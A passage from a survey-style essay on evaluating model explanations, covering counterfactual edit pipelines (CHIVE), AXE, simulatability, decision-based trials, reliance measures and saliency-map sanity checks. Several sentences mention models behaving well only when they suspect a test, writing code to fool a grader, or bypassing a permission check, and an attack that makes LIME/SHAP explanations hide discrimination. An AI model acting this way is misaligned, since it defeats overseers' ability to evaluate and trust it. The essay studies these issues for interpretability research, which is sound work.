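These measures need interesting behaviours and informative edits. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produces both automatically, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE first collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. A second language model reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.

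In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

`randomNum(max, min)` returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range.

An investigating agent then looks for the cause by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. It repeats this about 10 to 15 times, trying both to confirm the likely cause and to rule out others. Here it renamed the parameters `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` but left the arithmetic unchanged, and the error fell to 1 response in 30. Names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that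 the parameter names had caused Gemma's error. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the conclusion, and the researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

Even then, Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not the written conclusion, because a language model wrote the conclusion and may have missed part of the cause. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. The renaming changed it by 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims come from edits that the agent had thought worth trying, so they aren't obviously false.

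The gap between 15 and 50 makes the labels less likely to depend on chance. A frequency near one half, measured on 30 responses, has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such frequencies has a standard error of about 13. With a single cut-off at 30, many labels would therefore depend on chance.

An observer then reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. A tool for explaining the model counts as useful if an observer who has it does better than one who sees only the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read the model's internal activity, and none passed this test.

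### Predicting from feature attributions

A list of feature scores doesn't directly predict what the model will do on another input. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, derive a prediction from the scores using AXE, a method designed for models that work on tabular data. AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest scores, finds the $k$ cases in the dataset that are closest on those features to the case being explained, and predicts the model's output from its outputs on these neighbours. The explanations score well if the predictions match the model's output in most cases.

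For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, ignoring $X_2$, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). Take a case at (2, 2). If the explanation ranks $X_1$ first, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, and the guess is correct. If it ranks $X_2$ first, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters. The model outputs 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half, so the score is about 0.5.

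Rawal and colleagues developed AXE because they object to scoring explanations against a fixed "correct" one. For linear models, benchmarks often use the model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every input. Common scoring rules check only the order and signs of the features. An explanation therefore gets the same score for a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, as for one with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first. For images, the benchmark may use a region that people consider relevant as the correct explanation, even if the model used other pixels.

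These are good objections to bad answer keys, but not to planted mechanisms, which are facts about a particular model. The best evidence for AXE comes from models whose mechanism was known. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt an attack on LIME and SHAP, which both probe a model with synthetic inputs. The attacker's model uses race or gender to decide real cases but a harmless "foil" feature to decide synthetic ones, so the explanation hides the discrimination. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored the explanation that named race or gender above the one that named a foil. Two older measures, based on how much the output changes when features are altered, failed in half of their comparisons. But the researchers could tell which explanation was right only because they knew what the models had been built to use.

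AXE resists this attack because it never tests the model on an artificial case, but for the same reason it can't distinguish two features that always agree in the data. If a table has one column for the timestamp and one for the tumour, and the two agree in every row, both predict the model's output equally well. An explanation that names the tumour will then get a perfect score even if the model uses only the timestamp. To learn which one the model uses, someone has to find or make a case where they differ.

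### The choice of edits

Any score for how well an observer predicts a model's behaviour depends on the inputs chosen for the test, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Mayne and colleagues describe several poor ways to choose them. Changing one thing at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how factors combine. Inserting random words, or letting a language model edit freely, can produce irrelevant or nonsensical inputs. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to records of breast cancer patients, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent.

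Their own solution is to take real records from public datasets, such as records of patients with suspected heart disease, and pair each with another real record that differs in at most two fields. This keeps the cases plausible but has the same weakness as AXE. If no real patient has a tumour without a timestamp, no pair of records will separate their effects.

The choice of new questions can change the result a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares several ways of generating the new questions, which is a sensible check on any single choice.

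For CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues remove claims about behaviour with no concrete cause, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. They also remove edits that change several things at once or whose effect doesn't reappear when an agent repeats them. For Gemma, these filters and a rule that half of the claims must be true reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. Comparing the tools without the filters gave the same result, but the final set is still biased towards behaviour that has a clean explanation.

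Chen and colleagues say that users and developers should choose the test inputs they care about. For example, a hospital about to buy new scanners would test explanations on X-rays from those scanners. The score therefore describes an explanation's value for a particular purpose, and anyone who quotes it should say which inputs it covers.

### What the observer already knows

Prediction can also become a test of general knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues that Mayne and colleagues discuss, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The edited question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, an observer has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues let observers fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because questioning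 the model about every fact would take too long. As a result, an accurate explanation can score lower when the model has an unusual belief. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by staying close to the original input.

A more serious difficulty arises when the observer is a language model that can do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's professions from short biographies. On several datasets, the observers were right more than 70% of the time with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. To reach 70%, an observer must share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

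Explanations changed these predictions only slightly, and their content seemed to matter little. For the class "dentist", one method produced words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for the class, while another produced "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods had the same average score of 0.712 on a test with three medical professions.

Replacing the class names with labels like "Class 0" can stop observers from solving the task themselves, but Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. They tested a mock explanation that only linked each label to its real name, for instance Class 0 to "surgeon". It beat every real method for finding concepts, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

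Simulatability gain partly answers this objection, because it excludes what the observer already knew. But a gain near zero could mean that the explanation was empty or that the observer ignored it. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's mistakes, choosing tasks that observers can't solve from memory, and using several observers. Their own observers were fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and stronger ones may make better use of explanations. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak observers and misled strong ones, which did worse because of confident details that were often wrong.

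### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

People who want to know the mechanism object that an explanation can predict well and still be false. Of the two networks that agree on every archived X-ray, one detects only the timestamp, but the explanation "it detects the tumour" predicts both networks' outputs perfectly on the archive. Conversely, Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful description of it, but no person could use them to predict anything.

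An experiment by Mayne and colleagues suggests that this worry applies in practice. They replaced each model's explanation of its answer with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations had average normalized gains of 28% to 33%, against 30% to 36% for the models' own. Mayne and colleagues emphasise that the difference was consistent and take it as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But another model could supply most of the predictive value without any access to the original model's mechanism. A high score therefore shows that an explanation is informative about behaviour, which seems insufficient to call it faithful.

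AXE has a related problem. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) require a good measure to favour different explanations for models that make similar predictions through different mechanisms. But AXE uses only the dataset, the model's predictions and the explanation, so if two models make identical predictions on the dataset, it must give the same explanation the same score for both.

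A defender of prediction can reply that the test was too narrow, since the false explanation will fail once the timestamps are removed. This reply works whenever the two mechanisms behave differently on some input that researchers can produce. It doesn't work for the two XOR algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found in one network, because both give the same answer on every possible input. The difference between them still matters to someone who plans to alter the network's internal parts, though not to someone who only uses it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that implies nothing about the computation behind it.

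### Why test what anyone could measure

Researchers who can edit the prompt and run the model again don't need an explanation to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues concede that success on their test is "not useful in itself". They have to forbid observers from running or imitating the edit, because doing so would reveal the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy. Developers most want explanations when they have no other way to check the answer. For instance, a model may behave well in a safety test because it suspects that it is being tested, without writing this down. Such cases have no known ground truth, so nobody can measure how often a tool gets them right. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ask the same kind of question (why did the model do this odd thing?) in cases where the answer is known. If a tool does well, that is some reason to trust it in the cases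 that can't be checked, and they consider failure a bad sign.

This argument has an obvious gap, since the hard cases may be different in kind. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a shorter account of the work, says that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas developers often investigate more sophisticated conduct, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Developers also tend to make claims about what a model believed, for example that it viewed bypassing a permission check as legitimate. The researchers reply that such claims usually contain an unstated prediction. The claim about the permission check is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check if it had thought doing so was illegitimate.

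In a comment published with that account, one of the researchers says they expected tools that read a model's internals to help most where editing the prompt is impractical. For example, finding out whether a model refrained from serious harm only because it suspected a test would require a scenario that offers a chance to kill someone and still looks real, which is very hard to write. In CHIVE, by design, every behaviour depends on something in the prompt that an experimenter can edit. The researcher had still thought the tools might help there, and became less confident in them when they didn't. That seems the right response. The result leaves open whether the tools work in the harder cases, but anyone who relies on them there needs other evidence that they do.

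## The view that an explanation must improve people's decisions

On a third view, an explanation succeeds if it improves people's decisions. A radiologist looking at a heatmap needs to decide whether the patient has cancer, and rarely needs to predict the classifier's output, which is already on the screen. The heatmap succeeds if radiologists diagnose better with it than without it. Even a faithful heatmap doesn't help patients if radiologists make the same mistakes with it.

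*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) formalizes this view. It defines a task by the possible states of the world, the actions a person can take and a score for each action in each state. In its example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between. The value of an explanation is how much it raises the physician's average score.

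They also prove a result that makes it hard to leave people out of the test. Let $X$ be the input, $\hat Y$ the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from the two. Let $R$ be the best average score available to an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how often each piece of information goes with each state of the world. Then

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who could already have worked out everything in it. If this reasoner has all the model's input data, even the prediction adds nothing. But a real radiologist may overlook a faint shadow until a heatmap draws attention to it. Such explanations can therefore help only by making up for their readers' limits, and a test without people can't show whether they do.

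### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation and discusses when to use each. The most direct is *application-grounded* evaluation, in which experts do the real task, such as diagnosing patients with or without heatmaps. The paper also recommends comparing the results with those from explanations written by people, to show how much a human explanation would help. A good result is strong evidence that the heatmaps help with this job. But such a trial takes a lot of expert time, and it can't show that the heatmaps are faithful or that they would help elsewhere.

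*Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the essence of the real task but simplifies it enough for lay people to take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or predict a model's output, as in the simulation tests. Researchers can recruit more people for less money and vary one factor at a time, such as which kind of explanation people see when they are under time pressure. However, researchers can't tell from these simplified tasks whether a busy doctor would look at the explanation at all.

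In *functionally grounded* evaluation, researchers score explanations with a formula instead of testing them on people. The formula might count the rules in a decision tree or measure the share of a heatmap that falls on a planted watermark. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. It also suits immature methods and cases where experimenting on people would be unethical. When a model has a planted mechanism, researchers can use a formula to establish whether an explanation is true, which a hospital trial can't show, but they still won't know whether the explanation is useful to anyone.

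Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to the level at which they tested. They also hoped to link the levels by filling in a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Patterns in the table might show that seemingly different jobs have similar needs. A doctor at a bedside and a moderator of social media posts, for example, both have to decide a single case quickly. But every cell requires an experiment in a real application. Experiments on how people use AI advice have mostly been at the middle level. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 of them. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

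### Appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. These terms describe what people do, which can differ from what they feel. As Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, a client may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

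If an AI system's errors have no pattern, nobody can always follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person should then follow the AI if it is better on average than they are, and ignore it otherwise. Judging case by case is useful only when some errors are recognisable, and explanations are supposed to help people recognise them.

Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Since each decision has only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one.

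| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Correct advice rejected: under-reliance | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong advice accepted: over-reliance | 12 | 14 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |

The explanations raised accuracy by six points, yet the person now catches only 6 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 8. The rates of acceptance show how this happened. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 80% to 90%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60% to 70%. The person became ten points more willing to accept any advice, and accuracy improved because most of the advice was correct. In general, if acceptance of all advice rises by $\delta$ and the AI's accuracy is $a$, the person's accuracy changes by

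$$\delta a-\delta(1-a)=\delta(2a-1),$$

which here is $0.1\times 0.6=0.06$. A slogan such as "this system is usually right" might have had the same effect.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers should report reliance and accuracy separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations slightly raised appropriate reliance overall, but participants rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversely, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some measures against over-reliance increase under-reliance, and *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports this effect for explanations shown with confidence scores.

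The trade in the table is worth making only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm in total than the mistakes it adds. Suppose the AI's 20 errors are all missed tumours, and each rejection of correct advice sends a healthy patient for a needless scan. With the explanations, eight fewer patients have a needless scan, but two more tumours go unnoticed. If a missed tumour is more than four times as bad as a needless scan, the explanations do more harm than good.

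The AI alone would have got 80 decisions right, more than the person managed either way. To beat it, a person has to correct more errors than they introduce. In a small study, this can happen by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person accepts its advice on 7 chosen at random, the person beats the AI about 18% of the time. But accuracy isn't the only reason to keep a person involved. If a hospital employs radiologists to catch the classifier's mistakes, an explanation that makes them agree with it more often defeats the purpose. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls it naive to speak of meaningful oversight when explanations merely induce blind trust.

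Even the table leaves something out, because a person who accepts correct advice may have held the same opinion already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show the advice and let them revise. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switched to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}},\qquad
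\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{kept own correct answer}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}.$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Suppose the person in the example was initially right on 60 of the 80 cases and on 10 of the 20, and never abandoned an answer that the AI shared. Without explanations, the person switched to the AI's correct answer in 4 of 20 cases and kept their own correct answer in 8 of 10. With explanations, they switched in 12 of 20 and kept their answer in 6 of 10. RAIR therefore rises from 20% to 60%, and RSR falls from 80% to 60%. Both changes are much larger than those in the table because RAIR and RSR exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agreed.

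In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues also chose the cases so that the AI was right on exactly half. This is a useful precaution because, at $a = 0.5$, accepting the AI's answers more often, regardless of whether they are right, leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Persuasive but false explanations

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment supports Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that unfaithful explanations can still help people. In the experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Most of the benefit apparently didn't depend on what the heatmaps showed about the model.

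False explanations can also mislead experts. For *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. They also built an explanation that left out both and cited acceptable factors instead, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation as when they saw the classifier's actual rules. Such an explanation can match all of a classifier's outputs, because race and gender may be inferable from other facts about a defendant. Readers of long written explanations also tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic, according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

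A defender of the decision test can answer much of this. If an explanation persuades people equally well of right and wrong advice, researchers can detect this by reporting over-reliance separately. They can measure how much of a gain comes from an explanation's content by giving a control group random explanations. In the bail example, the experts had to decide whether to trust the classifier, and the explanation led them to decide wrongly. Lakkaraju and Bastani define a misleading explanation as one that leads its user to the wrong decision about trust, so their study was itself a decision test, and the false explanation failed it.

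The reply doesn't cover false explanations that do no harm on the cases tested. If a classifier relies on the timestamp but its heatmaps highlight the tumour, a trial can still show improved decisions as long as timestamps and tumours are correlated in the trial's images. A hospital that wants to use the classifier on new kinds of images therefore also needs to test faithfulness, meaning whether the heatmaps show what the classifier relies on.

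### The explanation, the interface and the person

The result of a trial also depends on things other than the explanation. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, stresses that an explanation's effect varies with its reader's knowledge, role and goals. The order of steps matters too. In one earlier experiment, people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues need such a first answer for their measures, so asking for it may change the behaviour they want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include one.

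Random assignment solves part of the problem. If two groups use the same screen and only one sees explanations, the difference between them is the effect of the explanations on that screen, for those people. A hospital choosing a system for its own staff needs exactly this figure. A researcher who wants to know why an explanation failed needs more, and Guo and colleagues propose comparing three quantities:

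$$R_X-R_\varnothing,\qquad R_X-R_H,\qquad B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}.$$

$R_X$ is the ideal reasoner's score with the full input, and $R_\varnothing$ is its score with no information about the case. Their difference is the most that anyone could gain from studying individual cases. $R_H$ is the ideal reasoner's score when it knows only the decisions people made without explanations, so the second quantity measures useful information that people had not yet used. The third quantity is the measured effect on people's average score $B$.

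These comparisons help show whether a failure lies in the explanation or in how the reader uses it. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations barely changed their accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgements, so there was little reason to expect a benefit. In another test, a language model standing in for a human auditor used features from a sparse autoencoder to judge whether a network's training data had included toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information needed, but showing the auditor three to five of them raised its accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. In this case, the remedy might be to train the reader rather than change the explanation. The ceilings are estimates, because the method has to sort complex inputs such as X-rays into rough groups, but they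 are more informative than a result of "no effect" alone.

### Simplified tasks and self-reports

Researchers often use an easier task or ask people whether an explanation helped, instead of running a real trial. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One group predicted the AI's answer, and another made the judgement themselves with the AI's advice. Each explanation either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

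People who predicted the AI's output preferred and trusted the similar meals more. People who made the decision themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, yet they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. A developer who chose an explanation by asking users what they liked would have picked the one that was worse for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's output, but can skim or ignore it when making a decision. Their "actual" task was also an online exercise for crowd workers, so results could differ even more between the laboratory and a hospital.

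Other self-reports have similar problems. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated reliance on an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Baer and colleagues found that unless the explanations were fully correct, people's ratings didn't track how well they could predict a simulated AI. This is a problem because users normally can't tell whether an explanation is correct, and they most need a warning when it isn't.

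This counts against easier substitutes for measuring decisions, not against judging explanations by decisions. The substitutes include the previous view's prediction tests, when researchers use them to forecast how well people will decide. The need to check each substitute against the real task before relying on it also makes the view laborious to apply.

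## Do attribution maps find the features a model is known to use?

An attribution map that would look the same for any network can't show what a particular network relies on, so researchers first tested whether the maps depend on the network. Later experiments tested whether the maps leave out features a network ignores, whether they find a mark it relies on, and whether people notice that mark without being told about it. Most of these experiments, from 2018 to 2023, used the image classifiers of the time, so their scores describe older networks, but Chapagai and colleagues still had similar doubts in 2026.

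### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network had learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained one.

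The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM adds up the activity in the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients, and produces coarse blobs. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at each step from the output back to the pixels, which gives crisp, attractive maps. Those maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's maps by those from Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

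The ranking of Integrated Gradients scores from most negative to most positive lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. But when they ignored the signs and looked only at the size of the scores, they could still make out the bird in the photograph after randomising several blocks. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies its gradients by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is black and the image shows a white digit on a black background, the background always scores zero, and the digit appears in the map whatever the gradients are.

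Adebayo and colleagues also noticed that the maps from the failing methods look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws lines where brightness changes sharply and involves no network at all. A tiny network shows how this can come about. It slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. If $(w*x)_{ij}$ is the filter's response at position $(i,j)$, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 where that response is positive and 0 elsewhere, then

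$$\ell(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,l\in\{-1,0,1\}}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}.$$

The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine responses around it are positive. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge the pattern changes, and a line appears in the map, even if the filter has learned nothing. People may still take the outline of a tumour or a bird as evidence that the network used the right part of the image.

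Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that an unchanged map doesn't always mean the method has failed. In a picture that contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the digit. Their maps would then be similar and both correct. A fairer test needs a task in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would respond to.

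They built several such tasks. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. In another, they cut off the lower part of half the digits and trained a network to recognise which ones were cut. Its Guided Backpropagation map of an intact digit differed clearly from a random network's. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

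The evidence consists of example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the network. On the ordinary photographs where the method failed, a developer would still get much the same map from a network that had learned nothing. It is therefore best to run the randomization test on images like the ones the developer cares about. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

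### Highlighting features that don't matter

Yang and Kim tested whether attribution maps highlight the wrong regions, using a scene classifier they had trained on scenes with objects pasted in at random. When they removed the object, the classifier became more confident on 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly, so the object evidently contributed less to the classification than the part of the scene it covered. A good map should therefore give that region less weight with the object than without it. A random choice of region would meet this condition in about half of the images. The plain gradient and GradCAM met it most often.

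They also adjusted the pixels in a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. In one example, the dog moved the output vector by a distance of 0.2, while the vector's length was 31.9. In over 80% of the images, most methods other than the plain gradient and GradCAM gave the region much more weight once the dog was in it. Someone reading such a map would see a brightly coloured dog and conclude that the network had used it.

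The result with the pasted objects is the more reliable of the two. An unchanged output shows that the dog as a whole had no effect, but some of its pixels may have raised the output while others lowered it. Yang and Kim counted only positive scores, so they would have penalised a map for correctly highlighting the pixels that raised the output.

A blank map would never raise a false alarm, so Yang and Kim also compared the weight on the object in the scene-naming network and in their object-naming one. GradCAM's maps differed a good deal between the two networks, as they should. The plain gradient's maps differed much less, although the method had done well on both tests for false alarms.

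### Finding a planted mark

Zhou and colleagues set a harder test by randomising image labels and then altering a region of the images in one class. The alteration was a watermark, pixel noise, blurring, or a change in brightness or hue. They trained 100 ResNet-34 classifiers this way, each on two bird species that are easy to confuse. About 70% of the classifiers exceeded 95% test accuracy. Because the labels were random, they could only have done this by using the alteration. For these classifiers, a correct map should put nearly all of its weight inside the altered region.

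None of the five methods reliably found the features the network was known to use. SHAP did best. When the region containing those features covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of 69% of its weight inside it, though a map coloured at random would put 40% there. The other 31% of SHAP's weight fell on pixels that couldn't explain the network's accuracy.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of mark. Methods often found a watermark that was present but failed to show when the absence of one mattered. The networks probably learned to detect the watermark and to predict "negative" by default. LIME works by hiding pieces of an image, so it can hide a watermark but can't add one. For the classifier that relies on a timestamp, the most dangerous mistake would be to call a patient healthy because the X-ray, taken at the general hospital, had no stamp. A heatmap of that X-ray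 would probably not show the reason.

When Zhou and colleagues varied the size of the watermark, SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, and the other methods showed no consistent pattern. Developers need more help finding small watermarks, since they can see large ones for themselves.

The researchers then let the birds carry some information as well, by keeping each original label with probability $r$. Here they needed a rule for dividing the credit, and they used Shapley values, treating the mark and the rest of the image as two players who share the classifier's accuracy. Guessing gives 0.5. A perfect classifier scores 1 with the mark alone and 1 with both players, and the rest of the image alone gives some accuracy $a$ of at most $r$. The mark's share of the gain over guessing is then

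$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\big]}{1-0.5}=1.5-a\ \ge\ 1.5-r .$$

At $r=0.8$, for example, the mark should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its scores for the other alterations did not follow the pattern. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying in a method based on Shapley values. However, SHAP divides up the output for one image, while this calculation divides up accuracy over many, so the mismatch isn't strictly an inconsistency.

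Results on text were similar. The researchers assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them, learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. The articles got only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, even though many people read attention weights as a measure of importance. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better. When trained to select between 7% and 15% of the words, all but one came close to the best possible selection, which contains only articles at the low end and every article at the high end. But when only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, these models often selected some from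 the other half too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on their hand-built network that counts coloured pixels, which ruled out the possibility that a trained network had used the marks in some unexpected way. They found that the result often depended on the settings. They scored each map by combining the share of its weight that fell on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it covered, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the baseline was black. Black is a common default, and nobody knows which baseline would be right for a chest X-ray. LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, found the relevant pixels but often got wrong whether they counted for or against the answer.

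Zhang and colleagues' network also casts doubt on the popular shortcut of scoring a map by adding or deleting the highlighted pixels and watching the output. Such edits produce images unlike anything in the training data, and a trained network might respond to them erratically. When they made their network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, the ranking of methods by one such score, based on adding pixels, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the true ranking, compared with 0.42 when the network responded predictably.

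### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these tests, the researchers knew where the mark was, but a developer checking a real network for hidden artefacts doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, the task was to estimate bone age, and the researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of children before puberty. They counted a network as defective only if adding the artefact to other images switched its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time, while the limit for a sound network was 10%.

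The comparison used a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the defective network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the blurred background, the figures were 0.13 to 0.21. The maps therefore showed a visible artefact to someone who knew to look for it, but not a subtle one. The maps of sound networks also resembled the ideal map for the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, even though those networks ignored the tag, so colour on the tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it.

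The researchers also compared the two networks' maps on X-rays without a tag, which may be the only kind a developer has. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39. They conclude that the maps gave no clear warning. But they class scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two sound networks differ from each other.

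The researchers also tested whether people can use the maps, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. They compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by one of three explanations: SmoothGrad, which produces heatmaps; TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept, such as a tag, that the user supplies as a set of example images; and influence functions, which pick out the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were as follows.

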